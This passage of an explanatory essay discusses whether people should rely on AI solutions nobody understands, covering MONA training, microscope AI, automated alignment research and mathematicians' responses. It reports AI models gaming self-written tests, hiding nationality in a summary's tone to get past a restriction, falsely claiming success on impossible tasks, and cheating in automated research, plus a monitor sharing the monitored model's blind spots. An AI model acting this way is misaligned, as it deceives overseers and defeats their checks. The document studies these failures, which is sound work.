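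In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, which its poor programs passed. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

In another experiment, a model had to summarise each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the summary. The researchers had made up the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. With ordinary training, the model never mentioned nationality but learned to encode it in the summary's tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but when the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it described the same income and expenses as "leaving very little disposable income". Anyone could have understood either summary without noticing that its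 tone encoded nationality. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality.

The approval must be given before the outcome is known. When the researchers based it on the loan decision that a separate, fixed model made from the summary, the hidden code reappeared. MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step, such as telling users what they want to hear. The language-model experiments used tasks with only two steps, and the longest plans were in a toy world where a program pushed boxes past a camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) used the same toy world but replaced perfect approval with approval that a model had learned, and found a trade-off between safety and capability.

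Farquhar and colleagues use AlphaGo's Move 37, from its second game against Lee Sedol, to illustrate what MONA gives up. Top players thought the move was a blunder, and people saw that it was brilliant only after the game. An overseer would have been unlikely to approve it in advance. A system trained with MONA could still surpass people, since they often recognise good ideas that they wouldn't have had, but its training wouldn't reward good ideas that they can't recognise. Because of this limitation, the researchers didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they thought could do only limited damage.

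MONA protects people's ability to follow an AI's solutions by giving up some superhuman ones. This would be a waste in Go, where the rules define winning exactly. It makes more sense for a task like running a company's finances, where a plan that people can't understand could be either brilliant or a way of faking the accounts.

### Reading what a model has learned

All these methods change what a system writes or does. With *microscope AI*, people would instead look inside a trained model to find out what it has learned about the world, then use that knowledge themselves. The model would never have to act or give advice. Of all the proposals, this comes closest to teaching people to solve problems on their own. Evan Hubinger described the idea in 2019 and credited it to the interpretability researcher Chris Olah.

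In a small example from astronomy, Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a neural network in 2022 on thirty years of data about the movements of the Sun, planets and large moons. They then used a program that searches for simple formulas to describe the force the network had learned between two bodies, and the program found Newton's law of gravitation. However, they recognised the law when they saw it, and they had designed the network around forces between pairs of bodies and built in two of Newton's laws of motion. Someone looking for an unknown law wouldn't know which structure to build in.

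Researchers can find many separate concepts inside large models, but nobody has extracted a major new scientific theory from one in this way. The closest result so far is perhaps the chess concepts that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero. If what a model knows has no short explanation, better tools for looking inside the model won't produce one. People would also have to apply the knowledge themselves, which could be much slower than letting the AI system do it.

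Tools that only show what a model is trying to do could still be useful. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about the risks of AI, points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that people who could see this would have some reason to trust the model's work even if they couldn't assess it directly. They would learn about the model's honesty but little about the solution.

### When the solution is a way of making AI safe

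Carlsmith is interested in this because he hopes AI systems will do much of the research on alignment. Human researchers are few and slow, and the work may have to keep up with rapidly improving AI systems. His nearer goal is a system that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building such a system is easier than aligning a superintelligence and would help with it.

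People can judge such research by its output, for example by reading a paper and checking its argument, or by the process that produced it. A detective who believes an alibi because it is detailed and consistent is judging both, since he also assumes that the suspect couldn't have invented so much detail. If the suspect were superintelligent, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. Researchers can also study a process by testing how well it carries over to harder work. For example, they could train a model on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones that they can still mark, to get some idea of how it will do on problems they can't mark. This test fails if the model is deliberately misleading them.

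Carlsmith thinks some kinds of research are much harder to judge than others. Some research aims to improve a number, such as how often a model gives in to a user's false belief. Some is like ordinary science, where researchers can run experiments and check the mathematics. He is fairly optimistic about both, and expects AI systems to use them to improve the tools for judging everything else. The third kind is conceptual research, which people can check only by judgement, as in philosophy. He doubts that debate or splitting up the work would let a large team of untrained online workers judge new research in string theory, and experts could be in the same position with superhuman research.

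A LessWrong commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argued that companies can eventually tell whether they have made AI more capable from measures such as revenue, but alignment researchers have no such measure. Carlsmith expects companies to work hard on judging AI systems' output anyway, because many profitable tasks require it.

### Plausible work with mistakes in it

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), argues that AI systems doing safety research could produce a convincing but wrong case that a new system is safe, even if they are not deliberately sabotaging anything. If developers train these systems on human approval, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones that human reviewers miss. Some will also be unlike human mistakes. For example, a system might name a file "scheming_test.py",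 revealing the test to the model being examined.

The mistakes may also be correlated. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a one in five chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if all ten papers rely on one theory of how models behave, and that theory has a one in twenty chance of being false, the real chance could be about one in twenty. Systems with the same training are especially likely to share such assumptions, and human reviewers may share them too. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing forms of debate can deal with this, because those methods break an argument into parts without properly accounting for how errors in those parts are correlated.

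Other sciences often correct such mistakes through further experiments, but the paper warns that an AI developer might release a dangerous system before anyone corrected the mistake. It doesn't show that this is likely, but current models do sometimes misrepresent their work. The paper cites a test with impossible programming tasks in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of cases.

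### Ten failures and 1,601 methods

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment on the easiest kind of alignment research to judge, in which the goal is to improve a numerical score. The experiment covered ten known failures of AI models, including deception, flattery and giving in to tricks that get round safety training. For each failure, five copies of an AI researcher based on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train it out of a small model.

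For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. A method that raised a model from 60% to 80% scored one half, because it closed half the gap to 100%. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any of them is zero, so a method couldn't win by doing well on just one benchmark. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

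The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark that the AI researchers had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the failures, 28 experienced human researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and the AI researchers beat their best ideas after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was unfair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the AI researchers' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. An automated check found cheating in 2.4% of all attempts, mostly resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance.

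To help people follow the methods, the study required the AI researcher to write a short paper before each attempt, explaining what it would do and why. It couldn't change the paper after seeing the result. A monitoring model compared the paper with the code and rejected the attempt if they differed in an important way. A similar check would have been useful for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. But the monitor and the AI researcher were both Claude Opus 4.8, so they might have overlooked the same things, which is one of the problems that Bowkis and colleagues describe.

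A specialist could probably follow most of the papers, because their methods mainly adapted ideas that people had already published. To reduce flattery, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own answers after filtering out or avoiding the flattering ones. The methods grew more complicated over time, but more complicated methods had little or no advantage over simpler ones from the same stage of a run. So people might be able to choose a simpler method without losing much.

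Reusing the methods is even easier, because each is a program that anyone with a suitable computer can run on another model. To adapt a method sensibly, a person would also need to know why it works and when it will stop working. None of the study's main results measures how well readers understood this. In a further test, an AI researcher chose about 2,400 training examples that brought an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to a safety score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. A person reading one example a minute could finish them all in a working week and still not know why so few had been enough.

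Reading all 1,601 papers would also take one person about 40 working weeks, at an hour each. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an AI system condense a large body of research into a few new studies that are as informative as possible. They would score these studies by how well a separate AI system could predict the original conclusions from them. People would have much less to read, but researchers would still have to find out whether people could learn as much from the new studies as the second AI system did.

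## Whether to rely on solutions that nobody understands

However AI systems are trained, some of their solutions will work even though nobody can explain them. People then have to decide whether to use such a solution now or wait until somebody understands it. Few writers who worry about this think people should always wait, but many think it would be dangerous to use a solution and never try to understand it.

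### Who would correct a mistake?

The main argument against relying on unexplained solutions goes like this:

1. A solver with a good record may still fail in new conditions.
2. Noticing and repairing the failure takes people who can judge the solver's work without its help.
3. People lose that ability, or never gain it, if they don't use it.
4. So a society that relies on solutions it could not have produced may be unable to correct them.

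This argument applies even if AI systems do their work well. Heidari and Mohseni assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers, and still think people should lead research. Such a system might still pursue the wrong goals or do badly in a new field. People would need a way to check for these problems that didn't depend entirely on the system itself.

The first premise is true of only some solutions. KataGo had an excellent record until someone trained an opponent to exploit its weakness, but a theorem with a valid proof stays true. A bridge designed using the theorem can still collapse if the engineers made a wrong assumption about the wind.

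To support the second premise, Park points out that automated water-treatment plants still need engineers who understand water chemistry, because every complicated system eventually fails in a way its designers didn't foresee. He also describes a small neural network that learned clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2. The network treated numbers as positions on a circle and added them by rotation, rather than memorising the answers. Nobody had taught it this method, and the researchers who analysed the network recognised the method only because they already knew the mathematics.

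Noticing that a solution has failed can take much less knowledge than repairing it. In 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the sedative thalidomide to severe birth defects, and manufacturers began to withdraw it. Researchers didn't identify the main protein through which it does this damage until 2010. The doctors only had to recognise the harm for themselves and have something else to prescribe. If people depend on a solution so heavily that they can't withdraw it, they have to repair it, and that usually takes more understanding.

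The studies of pupils, programmers and doctors suggest that the third premise is better supported for beginners than for experienced people. This justifies concluding only that a society *may* be unable to correct its solutions. The danger is greatest when a failure takes years to appear and people have no earlier solution to return to.

### Doctors already do this

Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it works, and they still prescribe lithium without that understanding. Heidari and Mohseni accept this practice and would let doctors use a treatment from an AI system as soon as clinical trials showed that it worked, while researchers kept looking for the explanation.

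This answers the objection, but only by giving up any general rule against using what nobody understands. Anaesthesia is also an unusually favourable example, because an anaesthetist watches the patient throughout and can quickly change the dose, while nobody watches that closely for a harm that appears after twenty years.

A harder objection is that if AI systems working alone could cure a disease years sooner, some patients would die because people had insisted on leading the research. Heidari and Mohseni reply that when people use solutions nobody understands, they give up some of their ability to foresee and correct the consequences. But they concede that speed sometimes matters more, and propose an urgent-need track on which researchers may leave even the investigation and interpretation to AI. The stakes must be exceptional, the people affected or their legitimate representatives must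 decide democratically, the researchers must disclose what they did, and explaining the results must get priority afterwards.

A democratic decision is hard to arrange in an emergency, though a parliament could agree in advance on what counts as an emergency. Even outside emergencies, a laboratory that spends five years explaining a treatment that already works can't spend those years looking for the next one. Heidari and Mohseni admit this and think the benefits of understanding justify the lost research time, but they don't estimate how much would be lost.

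### Trusting experts, and trusting other machines

Everyone relies on experts, and the philosopher Ortmann argues that relying on AI likewise requires only good evidence that it is reliable. Heidari and Mohseni answer that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but science also aims at understanding. This won't persuade anyone who doesn't already share that aim. Their better answer is that people can question a human expert and hold her responsible. Still, Ortmann seems to be right that good evidence of reliability is enough for relying on a pocket calculator.

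Heidari and Mohseni argue that even if other AI systems could check solutions, people would still have to check for themselves as long as they couldn't confirm those systems' reliability and aims independently of AI. This reason for human checking would be weaker if people had solved alignment and could verify that they had.

In practice, the objection weakens the second premise considerably. If an AI checker points out mistakes that people can then confirm, a few experts can do the work of many. But a society would still need some experts because, as Bowkis and colleagues warn, the checker and the solver may miss the same things.

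The last objection is that science loses understanding all the time and seems to survive. Heidari and Mohseni reply that earlier tools took over single steps and left people to judge the results, whereas AI can take over the whole cycle, including the criticism that would have exposed its errors. They judge a practice by whether it moves a community towards understanding or away from it. Their reply explains why AI could be different, but it doesn't distinguish a dangerous loss from a harmless one, such as the loss of speed at mental arithmetic.

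Some mathematicians are happy to have an answer before an explanation. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, welcomes AI proofs of statements that people could not prove, and compares them to the calculations that other scientists already leave to computers. He also gives an example of an explanation that came after a proof. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only ordinary arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree, and Évariste Galois later showed why by relating the question to the symmetries of an equation's solutions. According to Klainerman, Galois's theory transformed algebra, and mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's original proof.

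The example shows that an answer can be worth having before anyone understands it deeply. But people could read Abel's proof, and Galois was a mathematical genius. Klainerman expects people to keep supplying the new concepts because he doubts that AI can. If he is right, people have to stay good enough at mathematics to do so.

### Being governed by answers

Heidari and Mohseni also argue that a society governs itself only if its members can decide together what to pursue, and that they can't contest what they don't understand. This would apply even if the AI system never made a mistake. If an official refuses a woman's application for a disability pension on an AI system's advice, and can tell her only that the system is nearly always right, she has nothing to argue with, even if the decision is correct. As Park puts it, no institution can stand behind a verdict that no human understands.

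A defender of AI could reply that scientists and funders already choose most research questions without asking the people affected, and that a system which understood everyone's values might choose better. Heidari and Mohseni would welcome its suggestions, but they compare the choice to an election. Even if an AI system could predict the result with certainty, announcing the winner would not replace the vote, because the winner's authority comes from people having deliberated and voted.

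The comparison works for large public choices, but people are content to delegate many routine ones. It works less well when people can refuse, because a patient can turn down a drug without knowing how it works. The argument about self-government is therefore strongest for decisions that people can't refuse, such as the one about the pension.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence over society without any AI system trying to seize power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. A government that got most of its money from taxing AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, as is already the case in some oil-rich states. Each step in this direction might look sensible, since a company that kept people in charge could lose business to one that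 didn't. The steps could also reinforce each other, for example if companies that no longer needed workers used their wealth to change the law.

Heidari and Mohseni cite Kulveit and colleagues when they warn that a society which no longer understands the world gradually gives up control of it. The two arguments overlap less than the citation suggests, because Kulveit and colleagues' argument is about incentives. Citizens could understand every AI solution and still have little influence if nobody needed them for anything. Understanding would help them notice their loss of influence, but they would also need the power to change it. Governments may respond to this loss before it goes very far.

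### A test for handing over research

Heidari and Mohseni propose a two-part test. First, researchers should delegate a task to AI only if their community can still independently understand, defend and contest the resulting claims, and will keep the skills to do so. Second, accountable people should decide which questions matter and what the findings mean.

Whether to rely on a solution that nobody understands depends on the task. Researchers reviewing published studies can have an AI system search for them, because most of the understanding comes from putting the findings together. Replacing an ethnographer with an AI system would change the research, because the method is her relationship with the people she studies, whom she may live among. Researchers can most easily delegate the checking of their own work, provided they already understand it.

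Nobody can see whether a scientist thought about her data before asking a chatbot what it meant, so Heidari and Mohseni prefer requirements that other people can check. For example, a student can do an analysis live in an examination, and an author can answer a reviewer's questions without help. They also want papers to separate the references their authors have read and understood from those they have only skimmed. Many authors who have never used AI may also cite papers they have only skimmed.

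For results that fail the first part of the test, they distinguish *verified* findings, which people have checked by accepted methods, from *understood* findings, which people can also explain, defend and contest. They propose four rules for findings that are verified but not yet understood, on labelling, dependence, paid work on explanation, and priority.

### A drug that works for unknown reasons

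Suppose an AI system designs a drug for heart failure, and nobody knows how it works. In a large trial, 12% of patients on the standard treatment die within two years, compared with 9% of those who also take the drug. If regulators held the drug back for two years while researchers looked for an explanation, about 3,000 more people would die for every 100,000 patients who could have taken it.

Under Heidari and Mohseni's test, doctors may use a drug from an AI system even if nobody understands how it works. Doctors can run the trial themselves, defend the result and challenge it, and a named researcher is responsible for the conclusion that the benefit outweighs the side effects. Pharmacologists must also keep the skills to study such drugs without the system.

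The labelling rule requires the paper reporting the trial to state that nobody can explain why the drug works. This is little more than modafinil's package insert already states.

The rule on dependence applies to everyone who builds on the result. Another team may want to combine the drug with an older one because it thinks both reduce inflammation. That team has to state in its paper that the argument relies on a finding nobody understands. Without that warning, a third team could cite that paper, and after a few more papers the guess about inflammation would look like established fact.

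Somebody then has to find out what the drug does in the body. Heidari and Mohseni want funders to pay for this as research in its own right, and universities to give credit for it. Without that funding and credit, an ambitious young pharmacologist would do better to look for a new drug.

We can use the priority rule to decide which drugs to explain first. Suppose the same system has designed a hay fever spray that people use for a few weeks a year. If the spray stops working, their symptoms return. The heart drug should come first because patients may take it for the rest of their lives, and a harm that took ten years to appear would be discovered too late for many of them. If other companies have modelled their own drugs on it, one hidden fault could also affect all of those drugs.

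Priority seems the most useful of the four rules, because it directs scarce effort to where a failure would do the most damage. But the rules don't cover how much effort to make, or what to do if ten years of work produce no explanation. Heidari and Mohseni leave each field to decide how many unexplained findings it will accept. They also address the scientific community, and admit that its norms don't bind AI companies in the same way.

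### What mathematicians have asked for

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026), one of several public statements by mathematicians on AI, came out in June after a workshop in the Netherlands the previous autumn. It makes 23 recommendations, including that mathematicians disclose their use of AI, take full responsibility for whatever they publish with its help, and consider whether protecting the values of their subject is worth delaying results. It suggests that mathematical societies might require a human description of the central arguments in a machine's proof. It also calls on governments to pay for public computing facilities and consult experts instead of relying on press releases.

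The declaration is voluntary and has no means of enforcement. About 3,000 people had signed it by August, according to *Banach lattices and phase retrieval* (2026), and the International Mathematical Union had endorsed it. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Terence Tao calls it an excellent starting point and suggests a stricter standard, under which a proof that no human can properly explain is incomplete even if software has verified it. By that standard, the Riemann Hypothesis still has no complete proof. Heidari and Mohseni call the same situation "verified but not understood", which avoids an argument over the word "proof".

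On 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They wrote that solving problems is only a "tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and that mass-producing answers could damage mathematics. They called for urgent action by mathematicians, AI companies and society, but proposed no specific rules. More than 7,000 people signed it within a week.

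Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees with the medalists. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he predicts that their objections "will not age well", because what counts as understanding has changed before. For example, mathematicians came to accept computer-assisted proofs and the classification of the finite simple groups. He adds that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces. That fairly describes how mathematicians have coped in the past, but it assumes that there will still be a community of mathematicians to do this work.

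Timothy Gowers attended the Leiden workshop but signed neither statement. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports that he fears "the possible destruction of mathematical culture" but sees no practical way to slow AI down. He would give more credit to people who explain machine results than to people who generate them, a change that a university could make without any AI company's agreement. His proposal is close to Heidari and Mohseni's rule about paying for explanation.

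### Advice to the companies

Gowers joined the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), which has nine members and is based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. OpenAI had approached some of the members about an external advisory board, and they formed an independent group instead. They are unpaid. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Martin Hairer (2026) says they have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements.

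More than 600 people answered the group's request for views. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), dated 29 September, opens by asking companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that outsiders can't use. The rest is advice for companies that do it anyway. If a mathematician fully understands a result, they should publish it in the usual way and give talks about it. If nobody does, the company should:

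- look for earlier work that used the same ideas, and cite it;
- have a model rewrite the proof in the style of an ordinary paper;
- put it in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls;
- publish the prompts, the time taken and the estimated cost;
- provide a formal version as far as possible;
- say how many comparable problems the model tried and failed to solve.

The last request would help people judge the model as well as its solutions. A hundred solved problems are much better evidence of reliability if the model attempted 120 than if it attempted 10,000. AGMAI also wants companies to pay for the work of understanding their results, and existing nonprofit institutions to decide who gets the money. If companies chose the recipients, they could steer mathematicians towards the results that made their models look best.

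As the group itself says, none of this binds any company. A week later, OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports that OpenAI put them in a GitHub repository, with procedures for corrections and citations. OpenAI had consulted the group, but it evidently hadn't stopped testing problems on its internal model, and it presumably controls the repository. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose 752 members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, accused OpenAI of ignoring the group's central request.

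In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, Calegari (2026) says the papers contain "some tremendous ideas" but are atrociously written. He would rather mathematicians focus on how they hire, publish and train students, which they control, than on the behaviour of trillion-dollar companies.

Governments could impose rules that mathematicians can't. Park wants the United States to require AI systems that do consequential reasoning to state their most important claims in a form that software can check. He also wants public institutions where experts can examine the most advanced models for themselves. He accepts that a valid proof can start from false premises or answer the wrong question, so software checks would help most if these institutions provided people who could notice such errors.

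### Rules that keep people in practice

Aviation has binding rules of a kind that mathematics lacks. Since 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has required American airlines to train pilots in simulators to fly by hand at low speed, to cope without reliable airspeed readings, and to fly departures and arrivals manually. An airline that ignores this requirement can lose its permission to operate.

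The rules are weaker for ordinary flights. In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable, but didn't require it. Three years later the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA could not easily tell how often pilots did so. Regulators can count simulator hours more easily than they can track hand-flying in thousands of cockpits. Hand-flying may also give pilots too little practice at the mental skills of the job, which gave the pilots in Casner's study more trouble.

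Heidari and Mohseni propose something similar for science. Beginners would choose questions, carry out methods and interpret results without AI until senior colleagues judged them competent, and would then rely on it more as they gained experience. Doctoral examiners would ask students to criticise unfamiliar work on the spot. No regulator makes universities do this, and a supervisor whose students use AI from the first day may publish more papers. Heidari and Mohseni therefore want universities to judge supervisors partly by what their former students later do independently, though this takes years to assess.
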